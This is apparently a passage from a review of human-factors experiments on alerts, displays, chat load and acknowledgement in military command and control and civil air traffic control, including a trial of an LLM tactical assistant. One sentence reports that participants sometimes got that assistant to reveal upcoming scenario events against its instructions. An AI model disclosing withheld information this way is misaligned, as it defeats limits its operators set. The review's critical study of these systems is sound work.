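Software can also leave the screen mostly unchanged and draw attention to a change only when the operator has missed it. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) with 25 volunteers, mostly university students in military training, with an average age of 22. Each acted as mission commander for a convoy crossing hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew unmanned aircraft ahead of the convoy to look for missiles, and the commander could hold or reroute the convoy or reassign the aircraft. Three 70-inch screens and a touchscreen table displayed the information.

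An eye tracker recorded where the commander looked on the main map. If something important changed, such as the loss of an aircraft, and the commander did not look at the relevant area within three seconds, the software added a message, a red status light or a blinking box. Fixed rules, not AI, controlled these cues. Each participant completed one trial with the cues and one without, and the experimenters interrupted each trial twice with other work. Performance was scored out of 100, with 50 per cent of the weight on the convoy's remaining health, 35 per cent on completion time and 15 per cent on late strikes.

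Participants scored higher with the cues overall (p = .013), but the benefit depended on trial order. Those who began without cues did much better in their second trial, when they had them, while those who began with cues scored about the same in both.

Practice alone does not explain this pattern well. If the cues had done nothing, the people who started with them should have improved in their second trial because they knew the task better. Losing the cues may have cancelled the benefit of practice, or cues may help only people who have already learned the task. Jei and colleagues recommend a further experiment with separate groups, which would remove the effect of practice between trials.

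It is also unclear how the cues worked. In interviews, 88 per cent of participants reported not noticing them. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may have used the cues unconsciously, but participants may also have acted on a message without later remembering it as a special feature. With the cues, the median time to the first decision after an interruption fell from 11 to 7 seconds for complex decisions and rose from 4 to 5 seconds for simple ones, but neither change was statistically significant.

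The method is attractive for a command centre because the software shows nothing extra to somebody who is already looking in the right place. Jei and colleagues acknowledge that a visual cue on the main map does not help a commander who is looking at something else, and they are now testing sounds.

### A language-model assistant beside the map

Language models usually add text to the screen that operators have to read. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) measured how this extra reading affected people protecting a simulated industrial site. The ten participants worked for CAE, the simulation company that built the assistant. None reported military experience, and their average age was 45.

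Each participant had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Threats appeared on the map, including armed intruders, environmental hazards and false alarms. The participant sent a unit to investigate, read its report in an events window and then sent whatever was needed to resolve the problem. For example, if a drone reported that a suspicious person was a lost civilian, the participant could send a guard to escort them away.

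The assistant used three OpenAI models, which newer ones have since superseded:

1. At the start, o1 spent about two minutes writing a plan for the whole scenario from the mission goals, a list of threats, the available units and US Army manuals. Participants did not see this plan.
2. Whenever the simulation's event log changed, o1-mini turned the plan into a suggested next step, usually within about ten seconds.
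3. GPT-4o answered questions that participants typed.

Every participant completed four sessions, with and without the assistant at two levels of demand. The low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes. The high-demand sessions had 14, some at the same time. The assistant's window was inactive in two sessions but stayed on the screen in all four, which kept the map the same size. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the assistant's output.

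Participants rarely talked to the AI. In an average session, they gave about four yes-or-no answers to its questions and asked it roughly one question of their own. However, they looked at it a great deal, and as a result looked less at the map and the events window.

| Average per session | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
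| Time looking at the assistant | – | 109 s | – | 92 s |
| Time looking at the map | 363 s | 269 s | 386 s | 312 s |
| Time looking at the events window | 113 s | 74 s | 92 s | 65 s |
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Time until investigation | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |
| Time from investigation to resolution | 69 s | 90 s | 64 s | 51 s |
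| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 75.0 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Trust in the assistant | – | 70.0 | – | 52.5 |

Under high demand, participants investigated about 11.7 of the 14 threats without the assistant and 9.4 with it. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was "comparable" across conditions, but this is too favorable to the assistant. A person who leaves two more threats uninvestigated in a session knows less about what is happening, and the researchers themselves attribute the drop to distraction. The average response times do not reflect this harm because they exclude threats that nobody investigated.

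Participants resolved about the same number of threats in both high-demand conditions, just under six of 14. Having only one unit of each type may have limited how many they could resolve, however many they found. The score also counts all threats equally, so it would not reflect the benefit of an assistant that helped someone stop an armed attack while ignoring a lost civilian.

With the assistant, workload was higher at both levels of demand and usability was slightly lower, but with only ten participants both differences could be due to chance (p = .087 for workload). Some of the paper's test statistics do not match the p-values printed beside them, and its main analysis appears to treat the 40 sessions as if they came from 40 different people. The fall in investigated threats does not depend on that analysis, since it also appears in a direct comparison of each participant's two high-demand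 sessions (p = .006 after correction).

Participants' trust in the assistant fell from 70.0 under low demand to 52.5 under high demand. The researchers did not measure the assistant's accuracy objectively, so there is no way to tell whether participants were right to trust it less. They read the logs and judged most suggestions credible. But one participant received a message that more armed units were available when there was only one, and the assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water. The assistant had only a general description of the site and no data on the positions of units or threats, so it could not identify the closest unit, which a busy operator might want to know.

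The assistant's plan drew on the scenario files, and participants could sometimes get it to reveal the next event, against its instructions. That should have given them an unfair advantage, but they still did no better.

A newer model would probably invent fewer armed units, but operators would still have to look away from the map to read a paragraph. Price and colleagues suggest better integration with the simulation and a less text-heavy interface. The task may also have been too simple to need an assistant, since the right response was usually to send a suitable unit and leave it there. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well language models can plan, but fairly good evidence that a stream of text is a poor way to advise somebody watching a map. There is some doubt about both findings because the participants were inexperienced and had to learn the simulation and the assistant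 at the same time.

### When less on the screen is worse

These results only partly support the idea that operators do better with less on the screen. Dimming worked, and so did selective highlighting. In an experiment that Jei and colleagues cite, participants recognised the important parts of a military scene better when software highlighted only the relevant items, such as weapons, than when it highlighted every person and vehicle. Both methods reduced what competed for attention but left the rest of the picture in view.

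Simpler displays did harm when they hid information that operators needed for the decision. Users understood the situation less well when the map showed dots instead of labels. Participants chose worse plans when the screen showed only the recommended plan, without the agent's reasons. In the nuclear plants, computer displays made the control room more compact, but operators under pressure left some of the information unread. The language-model assistant had the opposite problem, because it added text that its users mostly did not need.

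Separating information into several simple displays also has a drawback. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in two experiments with maps, in *Quantitative effects of overlay clutter and information access effort*. Laying one map over another makes it harder to concentrate on either, but placing them side by side means looking back and forth to compare them. An operator checking whether an unknown aircraft is following a civil air route needs to see the aircraft and the route on the same map, while an operator counting friendly ships does not need the air routes.

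Expertise may change the balance, because experienced operators know which hidden details to ask for and can ignore symbols that would distract a beginner. Of the experiments with AI-style output described here, only the Navy dimming study is known to have used experienced operators. The others relied largely on students, company staff or small samples of unspecified users. A test on ten office workers can show that text draws attention away from a map, because reading does that to everyone, but it is a poor guide to how many threats a trained watch team would miss.

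## Laboratory experiments on alerts

Alerts can help operators who are not looking at the part of the screen where a good layout would help them. But they can also interrupt more important work or lead operators to stop checking the screen unless prompted. In most of the experiments below, a simulation, not a working AI system, generated the alerts. Those experiments show how people react to alerts that researchers know to be right or wrong, but not how often a real system would be wrong.

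### A map with and without automatic alerts

*Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3* (Barnett and Ross, 2008) describes two experiments with simulated versions of two US Army systems, FBCB2 and SHIELD. FBCB2 (Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below) is a map and messaging system for tanks and other vehicles. It shows the positions of friendly vehicles and of enemy units that soldiers have reported. SHIELD, a research tool, added automatic warnings of hazards, such as a vehicle approaching a minefield.

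Six soldiers and 12 students took part in the first experiment. Each monitored the map for two 15-minute sessions, one with alerts and one without. An alert consisted of a sound in the headphones and a box of text, and participants did not have to respond to it. Five kinds of event triggered an alert: a unit nearing a minefield, a unit nearing a contaminated area, a unit crossing a boundary, a new friendly unit and a new enemy report. The pace rose from 10 events in the first five minutes to 30 in the last five. Every five minutes the screen went black, and participants answered questions from memory, such as which objective the commander's unit was heading for. They also rated their workload on the NASA-TLX.

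Barnett and Ross expected alerts to improve situation awareness when little was happening and to harm it when a lot was. They found neither effect. Workload averaged 42 with alerts and 47 without, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .15).

Students had better situation awareness with alerts (p = .03), but soldiers did not. Barnett, Meliza and Ross (2006) had presented this as the experiment's main result in *Automated Feedback and Situation Awareness in Net-Centric C3 Systems*. The pattern was probably chance, although it would make sense for alerts to mainly help people who did not yet know what to look for. The researchers tested the two groups separately only after noticing a difference in the data, a direct test of whether the groups reacted differently was not significant (p = .11), and the pattern did not recur in the second experiment. The two reports also give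 different average scores for the same sessions, although in both the gap between alerts and no alerts is under two points.

Participants in the first experiment scored about 89 out of 100 on the questions, which left little room for improvement. For the second experiment, with 11 soldiers and 15 new students, the researchers added more types of unit, a sixth kind of event and harder questions. The alerts now included a picture of the event, which stayed on the screen for five seconds. The busiest five minutes had 36 events, so alerts could have been showing for three of those minutes.

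Scores fell to about 56, and alerts still made no significant difference. Participants averaged 55.2 with alerts and 56.5 without (p = .50). Judging from the published statistics, the true effect is probably between a loss of about five points and a gain of about three. Alerts did reduce workload, from 55.0 to 50.3 (p = .03).

Barnett and Ross suggest that participants felt less mental demand because they left some of the watching to SHIELD, as they might to a teammate. In the exit questionnaire, participants leaned towards agreeing that soldiers need not look for unsafe situations because SHIELD could do it. If this explanation is right, relying on SHIELD to save effort could be dangerous when it misses something, but neither experiment tested this.

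The experiments show that alerts do not automatically improve a person's grasp of the whole battle, but two limitations leave open whether alerts are useful in other ways, such as helping a distracted commander to avoid a minefield. First, the questions were not directly about the events that triggered alerts. SHIELD might announce a new friendly unit, for example, while the question was how many friendly units had reached the objective. Second, participants had nothing to do but watch the map, whereas a vehicle commander spends much of the time looking for the enemy outside.

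### Reaching someone who is looking elsewhere

*Effects of Alerts on Army Infantry Platoon Leader Decision Making and Performance* (Krausman, Pettitt and Elliott, 2006) describes an experiment with infantry platoon leaders. Each officer sat at a workstation in a simulated command vehicle, with a map, a drone video feed and a window for text messages. Researchers played the company commander and other members of the unit, and sent the officer reports of ambushes, minefields and chemical attacks. About nine times in each scenario, an alert announced a text message and continued until the officer clicked to open it.

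In the first experiment, twelve officers tried three kinds of alert: a red box in the message window, a beep in the headset and a vibration on the upper arm. They took significantly longer to respond to the red box than to either of the others. Eight of the 12 took more than ten seconds to respond to the red box, compared with one for the vibration and none for the beep. Response times for the beep and the vibration did not differ significantly.

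In the second experiment, 11 officers used the red box alone, with the beep or with the vibration. They responded faster to both combinations than to the box alone, and about equally fast to each. Krausman and colleagues call the box "54% slower" than the beep in the first experiment, but they also write that visual alerts can double response times. These statements are consistent if the percentages are reductions from the response time for the box alone. The beep would then have cut response time by 54 per cent and the vibration by 41 per cent, and adding either one to the box would have cut it by up to 63 per cent.

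The second experiment did not test a beep or a vibration on its own, so it can't show that people respond faster to an alert that uses two senses than to a beep alone. The better argument for combining signals is that one of them can go unnoticed. The officers warned that engine noise and radio traffic could drown out a beep, and that the motion of a vehicle could mask a vibration. A red box would still be on the screen when they next looked at it. These were informed opinions rather than results, because the officers were sitting at a stationary workstation.

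Officers also found the red box with a beep more annoying than the red box alone (p = .03). There was no such difference for the vibration, perhaps because it did not compete with the radio. Officers said the red box alone forced them to keep checking for it, which they considered impossible while running an operation.

The researchers measured only response times and the officers' opinions. Although the paper's title refers to decision making, they did not assess whether the officers understood the messages or made good decisions afterwards. For what it did measure, the study is good evidence about AI-enabled C2 systems, because the participants were trained for the job and a person studying a drone feed will have the same trouble noticing a red box whether a colleague or an AI sent the message.

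### False alarms or misses

Neither set of experiments showed what happens when alerts are wrong. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) asked 24 students to act as gunner and robot operator in a simulated tank. The students had to look for people around the tank, look for targets through a robot's camera and answer spoken questions, all at the same time. Each 15-minute drive passed ten hostile soldiers and ten civilians. A simulated target recognition aid pointed towards hostile soldiers, but never civilians, using an icon on the screen and a belt that vibrated on the side where the target was.

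Half the students had cues that were prone to false alarms and half had cues that were prone to misses. Both versions were right on 12 of 20 occasions:

| | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Target present, cue given | 10 | 2 |
| Target present, no cue | 0 | 8 |
| No target, cue given | 8 | 0 |
| No target, no cue | 2 | 10 |

The two columns are mirror images, much like one mediocre detector with its threshold set first very low and then very high.

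Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when there is an alert, from reliance, which means taking no precautions when there is none. With the false-alarm-prone cues, reliance was safe because there was never a hostile soldier without an alert, but compliance wasted time. With the miss-prone cues, compliance was always worthwhile, but anyone who relied on the absence of an alert would miss eight of the ten soldiers.

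Which fault did more harm depended on attentional control, the ability to concentrate and to switch between tasks. The students rated their own on a questionnaire, and the researchers divided them into a lower and a higher group. Averaging the three drives in Chen and Terrence's data gives these shares of hostile soldiers found:

| | False-alarm-prone cues | Miss-prone cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lower attentional control | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
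| Higher attentional control | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

A likely explanation is that students who found it hard to switch tasks relied on the cues to know when to switch. They could concentrate on the robot until the belt vibrated, then look where it pointed. This worked well when the system never missed a soldier but badly when it missed most of them, especially under pressure. With miss-prone cues, the lower group found 60 per cent of the soldiers when they only had to watch the robot's video, but 40 per cent when they had to drive it. The higher group found at least 60 per cent throughout, which suggests that they kept searching for themselves.

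The higher group seems to have had a different problem. With false-alarm-prone cues, they found only 60 per cent of the soldiers, even though the system had pointed to every one. In an earlier experiment, students with perfect cues had found more than 84 per cent. The higher group had probably begun to ignore the cues, but the researchers did not track eye movements, and the two groups reported similar trust in the system.

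Chen and Terrence conclude that people with higher attentional control did better with miss-prone cues. This was true for spotting civilians and for finding targets through the robot, but the table does not support it for hostile soldiers. A later account of the same experiment, *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, describes this group's performance on hostile soldiers as similar with either fault. The discrepancy probably arose because the original analysis also divided students by spatial ability, which left two of the eight groups with only one person each.

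The same account describes the experiment with perfect cues, on 20 students. The cues helped them find more hostile soldiers, do better at the other two jobs and feel less workload. But the share of civilians they noticed fell from 45 per cent without cues to 28 per cent with them. Even an alert that is never wrong can therefore draw attention away from things it does not cover. For example, a crew with excellent missile alerts might become slower to notice a small boat.

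*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) extended this work from cues to advice. Participants managed four ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, an intelligent agent that recommended new routes as the situation changed. Its recommendations were prone either to false alarms or to misses, and were right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The type of fault again affected how well participants found targets, as well as their route changes and situation awareness. Cluttering the scene with friendly soldiers also affected several measures. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reprints a fuller account, in which RoboLeader shortened missions when its advice was always right.

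### One threshold for different people

A manufacturer that ships every console with the same alert threshold sets the same balance of misses and false alarms for every operator. If these 24 students were typical, a threshold that produces more false alarms would be better than one that produces more misses, because moving from miss-prone to false-alarm-prone cues raised the lower group's score by 23 percentage points and lowered the higher group's by about two.

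That result may not apply directly to a command post. Half of the 20 occasions involved a real target, so even the false-alarm-prone cues were right 56 per cent of the time. Where threats are rare, a far smaller share of alerts is real, and people might well ignore cues that are nearly always wrong. The scores also count only the targets that students found, not any shots they fired at nothing or at civilians. Students noticed 36 per cent of the civilians with false-alarm-prone cues and 49 per cent with miss-prone ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but one that large would matter to a real gunner.

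A single reliability figure is not enough to judge an alert system. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who found that automation less than about 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. That is a useful warning about very poor systems, but overall accuracy is a poor measure when threats are rare. If 5 tracks in 1,000 are dangerous, a system that never raises an alert is right 99.5 per cent of the time.

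Operators could instead set their own thresholds, which would suit the differences between people. But if two consoles in a crew use different thresholds, one operator may see an alert that a colleague does not, and each may assume that the other has the same warning. A safer compromise would be to use a common threshold for anything that could kill someone and let operators set their own for lesser matters. It would be premature to assign thresholds by questionnaire, because the evidence comes from two dozen students who rated their own attention.

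### Alert fatigue and graded alerts

None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure alert fatigue as crews experience it. The students with SHIELD watched the map for half an hour, the officers took about an hour and a half to complete three scenarios, and the tank crews drove for 45 minutes. A person might tolerate eight false alarms in a 15-minute drive but respond differently after six months of them.

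Computer security has a more developed account of alert fatigue, because its analysts face long queues of automatic alerts every day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* proposes a measurable definition, under which fatigue is present when any of three quantities exceeds a limit set for the site: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, or the decline in the quality of their decisions.

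A military unit could collect the same figures, but they would not show why operators were failing. In the language-model experiment by Price and colleagues, for example, the participants who left threats uninvestigated were apparently distracted rather than worn down by earlier false alarms. To identify fatigue, researchers would need to show that people respond less to the same alert, at the same workload, after seeing many false ones.

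Graded alerts might reduce the problem by showing how urgent or certain each alert is, so that operators do not have to treat them all alike. Recent proposals go further than the evidence supports. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) examines how to match the confidence shown on a security alert to the analyst's decision. Its findings come from simulation, and it leaves a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners to future work. Without such a trial, it is unclear whether analysts would use the grades sensibly or ignore every alert below the top grade.

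Software can also grade alerts by controlling the order in which people see them. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared an open list of all current alarms from a team of robots with a queue that presented one alarm at a time, starting with the quickest to deal with. Related work on the same two arrangements suggests that the queue can keep performance steady at finding targets and dealing with robots' failures. An air defence crew would need a different order, however, because this one would put a ten-second radio fault ahead of a missile that takes a minute to deal with. Showing one alarm at a time would also prevent the crew from seeing how many others were waiting.

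The closest recent military evidence is a 2026 convoy experiment by Jei and colleagues, in which software alerted the commander only to changes the commander had missed. Withholding unneeded alerts is a promising way to limit fatigue, but the sessions were too short to show whether it does.

Results from security teams apply only partly to military work. Both jobs involve rare threats and far more alerts than anyone can examine closely, so the same measures of fatigue should be useful in both. The acceptable limits will differ, because a security analyst can often return to a doubtful alert an hour later and read the records, while an air defence operator may have a few minutes to decide and no chance to revisit the decision.

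### Choosing an alert

The experiments show most clearly that a change on the screen is not enough for an operator whose eyes are busy elsewhere, and that a sound or vibration gets a much faster response. They do not establish whether sound or vibration is better. On the destroyer, an operator listening to several voice circuits may miss another beep, so vibration is worth testing there. People also differ in which cues they rely on. In the tank experiment with unreliable cues, 41 per cent of students relied mainly on the belt and 36 per cent mainly on the icon, and those with better spatial ability tended to prefer the belt.

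It is less clear when a system should alert the operator. SHIELD announced every new friendly unit, which made the work feel easier but did not measurably improve understanding. It seems more sensible to interrupt operators only for events that require action soon and that they may not have seen, and to show the rest on the map without an alert. That rule goes beyond the evidence, since no experiment here compared a short list of alerts with a long one.

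The platoon leaders asked for different sounds or vibrations for routine and urgent messages. Krausman and colleagues also suggest using a siren to signal a chemical attack, so that operators know what the alert means before they open the message. They did not test either idea. A fair test would include some urgent messages that the software had wrongly marked as routine, because an operator who has learned to trust the routine signal may leave those until last.

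## Experiments on message load and acknowledgement

After noticing a message, an operator still has to read it, decide whether it matters and perhaps reply, all while continuing the main task. Few military experiments have measured how this affects performance, and fewer still have compared ways of acknowledging a message. None of the available evidence involves modern AI. The most direct evidence on message load comes from a simulated missile control station, and most of the evidence on acknowledgement comes from civil air traffic control.

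### Missile controllers who answered chat first

The Tactical Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile that can change target in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes experiments in which 42 Navy participants supervised simulated Tomahawks on two screens. One screen showed the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar. The other had a chat box and a table for choosing which missile to redirect. Throughout the experiments, participants received questions in the chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30. The experimenters used response time to measure workload and the accuracy of the answers to measure situation awareness.

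The experimenters told participants repeatedly that retargeting came first and chat last, but many still answered every waiting question before they turned to an urgent retargeting problem. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a question ten seconds after notice of a retargeting situation. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, which combined the speed and accuracy of their decisions (r = −0.29, p = .008).

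The correlation is weak evidence. Cummings had not planned the analysis and calls it exploratory, and the correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The p-value fits about 80 observations better than 42, so the analysis probably counted several sessions by the same person as independent. With 42 observations, p would be about .06. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because anyone who spends the first ten seconds on chat will decide later. And some participants may have turned to chat because they were already struggling with the missiles. But the behaviour itself is hard to dismiss, since Navy personnel did it against explicit, repeated instructions.

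The interface may have encouraged participants to prioritize the questions. The chat box had three categories of message: general information, missile status, and "action" messages, which were requests for the controller to do something or inform a superior. The questions arrived as action messages, the most important category, even though participants had been told that the questions were their lowest priority.

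Cummings proposes an adaptive interface, in which software would pick out the relevant messages and hold the rest until the operator is between tasks. She cites office experiments in which delaying messages reduced disruption and messages about the current task disrupted people less than irrelevant ones. Timing the messages is difficult because interruptions do the most harm while a person is planning an action or judging its result, and software cannot easily detect either. Holding messages back can also leave the operator without information they need. In Cummings's example, software hides a conversation between two ships about minor weapons faults from a controller on a third ship. When the third ship has a major failure and must hand its missiles to one of the other two, the controller doesn't know about the faults.

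A chat window can also be reorganised without hiding anything. Ockerman (2012) describes a 2006 study at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory of three changes to chat for a command-and-control task: a separate list of messages addressed to the user, links to objects, and a single window for all the chat rooms. The separate list might help a controller who answers each question at once for fear of losing it. It would probably help more if it also showed retargeting orders, above the questions.

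### Replies with fixed meanings

Civil air traffic controllers can send pilots short text instructions through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), and pilots usually answer by pressing a button. The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, part of the rules for US controllers, defines each reply and specifies which ones close a message.

| Reply | Meaning | Closes the message? |
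|---|---|---|
| WILCO | The crew understands the instruction and will comply | Yes |
| UNABLE | The crew cannot comply with the instruction | Yes |
| ROGER | The crew has received the message (used for information, not instructions) | Yes |
| STANDBY | The crew will answer shortly | No |
| Logical acknowledgement | A technical receipt, sent only where the system requires one | No |

A machine receipt cannot close an instruction. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*, explain that pilots may see only ACCEPT and REJECT buttons, and that ACCEPT can go out as WILCO, ROGER or AFFIRMATIVE depending on the message. Pilots must reject an instruction if they cannot comply with every part of it. Some aircraft show the buttons only after the pilot has opened every page of a clearance, while others let the pilot accept it before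 the last page has appeared.

The ICAO's *Oceanic Errors Safety Bulletin (OESB)* (2017) warns that a controller's STANDBY reply may appear on the same screen as the pilot's original request, and that pilots must not mistake the request for a new clearance. A pilot who has asked to climb and sees the requested altitude beside a new reply could easily make this mistake.

Many systems also limit the time for a reply. A patent document from the European Patent Office describes a 100-second timer that restarts when the pilot sends STANDBY, so a pilot who sends it after 20 seconds has 120 seconds in all, and one who sends it after 99 seconds has 199. Once the timer runs out, the pilot cannot reply. According to a second document from the European Patent Office, crews sometimes send STANDBY to gain time, so the reply does not always mean that somebody is considering the message.

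Designers must also decide what happens to a message when it expires. An expired query may disappear before anyone deals with it, as one did aboard a US radar aircraft in 1994, shortly before American fighters shot down two Army helicopters. The FAA's *Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)* sets a safer rule for civil controllers. A controller who is unsure whether a clearance arrived must keep protecting the airspace it covers until the crew gives an operational reply. This works because the controller can safely assume that the aircraft could be in either place. A commander waiting to hear whether a battery has ceased fire may have no equally safe assumption.

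### Text compared with a spoken read-back

Text exchanges take longer than voice exchanges. *Data-Linked Pilot Reply Time on Controller Workload and Communication* (Prinzo, 2001) cites earlier simulations in which a complete exchange took 19 to 21 seconds by data link and 8 to 10 by voice. In another simulation, with 9,036 messages, about three-quarters of exchanges took between 10 and 16 seconds, but some took more than 200. The FAA therefore tells controllers not to use text for urgent clearances unless voice is not feasible.

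Prinzo tested whether waiting for a reply increases workload. Eight experienced controllers handled the same simulated arrivals twice, using both voice and text. In one session, the people playing the pilots answered text messages immediately, and in the other they waited about 11 seconds. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 45 with immediate replies and 50 with delayed ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but eight people are too few to rule out a real effect. An earlier study by Prinzo had found higher workload with voice and text together than with voice alone, possibly because controllers have to remember a normal waiting time for each channel to know when a reply is overdue. Staff officers who use radio, chat and a map system together would have to remember at least three waiting times.

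Controllers took 4.4 seconds on average to send a text message and 2.4 seconds to speak one, but they used some of the extra time to deal with other aircraft. They prepared a text early and pressed send when the aircraft it was meant for reached the right point.

Prinzo also reports that text messages were "more accurate", but accuracy in this experiment meant keeping to standard wording, which is easy when the controller picks the message from a menu. The simulation could not test whether pilots understood text better, because the people playing the pilots were following a script. In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, Martin (2013) studied flight crews and also found that they replied more slowly by text. Longer messages led to more requests for clarification and more errors.

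Text and voice messages prevent different mistakes. Cardosi and Lennertz point out that a pilot can reread a text as often as necessary and cannot accept one meant for another aircraft, which can happen with spoken instructions on a shared radio frequency. But a spoken read-back lets the controller hear what the pilot thinks the instruction was, whereas a WILCO reply is the same whether or not the pilot has read the message correctly.

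*CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023), from ASRS, the US system for voluntary aviation safety reports, describes a crew that received a text clearance to follow a published departure route and expect 13,000 feet. "Expect" gives notice of a later altitude, but both pilots read it as "except" and set 13,000 feet as the altitude to climb to. The aircraft overshot its assigned altitude, and a controller had to issue a new clearance. If the crew had read the clearance back aloud, the controller might have heard the wrong word, although controllers miss some incorrect read-backs.

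Having two people read a message is a safeguard only if they read it independently. If one pilot reads it aloud, the other tends to see what they have just heard. Cardosi and Lennertz recommend that both pilots read the message silently and then confer. Their earlier review of seven airlines found that only one taught this, two told one pilot to read the message aloud, and four specified no procedure. The same risk exists in a command post when one officer reads an AI summary aloud to another who is supposed to check it.

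Crews also lose track of which messages they have answered. In an incident described in CHIRP's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) growing pains*, pilots told a controller that they had received a descent instruction. They then saw in the message log that they had never acknowledged it and that a second message was waiting. They had missed a confirmation step on the second page.

### WILCO before the work was done

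North Atlantic flights have provided a large, unplanned test of how reliably a WILCO reply shows that a crew is carrying out an instruction. In December 2024, the Canadian control centre at Gander began sending route changes to aircraft by text before they entered oceanic airspace. About five minutes after a crew answered WILCO, the controller sent a second message asking for the assigned route, and the aircraft's flight computer supplied the route it was using. The FAA's *North Atlantic (NAT)* explained in January 2026 that crews often answered the second message before they had loaded the new route. The computer then sent the old one, which set off an alert on the controller's screen.

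Gander returned to voice for these route changes in May 2025. NAV CANADA, which runs the centre, cited controller workload and pilot confusion. The NBAA (2026), a business aviation association, reports that Gander recorded 475 lateral errors in 2025, 71 per cent more than the year before. The use of text can't fully explain that rise, because the centre used it for these route changes in only about four months of 2025, and the wider procedure for oceanic clearances had also changed.

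Text clearances resumed in July 2026. NAV CANADA's *Gander Flight Information Region* (2026) describes a redesigned message that automatically joins the new route to the rest of the flight plan. It also tells crews to answer WILCO only after they have loaded, reviewed and activated the route. WILCO is therefore stronger evidence than before, because crews now use it to confirm that they have activated the route as well as that they intend to comply. However, controllers have to wait longer for the reply, and under the general US rules WILCO still means only "will comply".

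The route query did better than WILCO because its answer contained the route itself. According to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for flight operators, the controller can use the answer to check that the crew received the right clearance, that they loaded the right route, and that the aircraft's computer agrees with the ground system. The answer is in effect a read-back by the machine that will fly the route. A drone or an AI agent given a task could similarly return the target, area and time limit it had stored, for the sender's software to compare with the order. These details would have to come from the plan the machine was going to carry out, because a language model can restate an order perfectly and still pass the wrong coordinates to the aircraft.

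### How often soldiers want a robot to report

In *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* (2018), Barber, Abich and colleagues studied messages from a robot to its user. Twenty-nine soldiers from an officer candidate school moved through a simulated city and picked out armed people, while a robot they could not see travelled a separate route. The soldiers could ask the robot at any time for either a picture of its surroundings or a count of the threats there.

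The soldiers asked for a report every 12 seconds on average. It would be a mistake to build that figure into a real robot, because the experiment gave soldiers good reason to keep asking. The simulated robot had new information only every ten seconds, and soldiers had to judge whether its route was safe by looking for three dangerous reports in a row. The effect of workload is a more useful result. Soldiers asked for about 12 or 13 reports per route when 15 or 30 people a minute appeared in front of them, but only 9 when 60 did. Barber and colleagues therefore advise against having a robot report at fixed intervals and suggest adjusting the rate to what the soldier is doing.

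Seventeen soldiers mostly chose text and 12 mostly chose pictures, a split that could easily be due to chance. Most tended to stay with one format from route to route, but 25 of the 29 used both at least once. A designer could reasonably let soldiers choose a default and keep the other format one click away.

In another part of the experiment, the robot asked the soldiers for help 32 times in about ten minutes, for example to choose a route around an obstacle. They chose correctly 72 per cent of the time when arrows traced each whole route, and 55 per cent when short arrows showed only the initial direction. Each answer took four or five seconds, so all 32 took more than two minutes. The simulation paused while the soldiers answered, so the experiment could not measure how many armed people they would have missed in that time. The robot also received no orders that it had to confirm, so the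 experiment did not test whether it had understood one.

### What a click costs and what it proves

If an operator receives two messages a minute and spends four seconds acknowledging each, acknowledgement takes eight minutes of every hour, plus the time needed to return to the interrupted task. The sender may have to click too. In an earlier design for the air traffic display that Prinzo used, the pilot's WILCO ("will comply") reply disappeared after a set time. Prinzo kept it on the screen until the controller cleared it, because a controller looking elsewhere might otherwise miss it. This precaution is sensible, but it means every instruction needs one click from the pilot and another from the controller.

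Some required acknowledgements show little about whether the operator can comply. ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2018_002* (2018) covers a message that sets a maximum delay for incoming texts. Pilots must press ACCEPT even if their aircraft cannot apply the limit, so that the message does not stay open. The system sends this as ROGER, which correctly indicates that they received the message, and separate guidance tells them to add that the timer is unavailable. Even so, the procedure gives pilots practice in accepting instructions that their aircraft cannot carry out.

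None of these studies measured whether people who must click on every message stop reading them. The crews at Gander may have answered WILCO too early out of habit, or because they misunderstood a new procedure. An experiment could separate habit from confusion by giving trained operators a long run of routine messages with an occasional order they should reject, such as one sending a unit into a minefield already marked on the map. One group would have to acknowledge every message, and the other only orders. Comparing the share of bad orders each group accepted would show how much having to acknowledge routine messages affects whether operators catch such orders.

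## Accident investigations: Vincennes, the Black Hawks and Patriot

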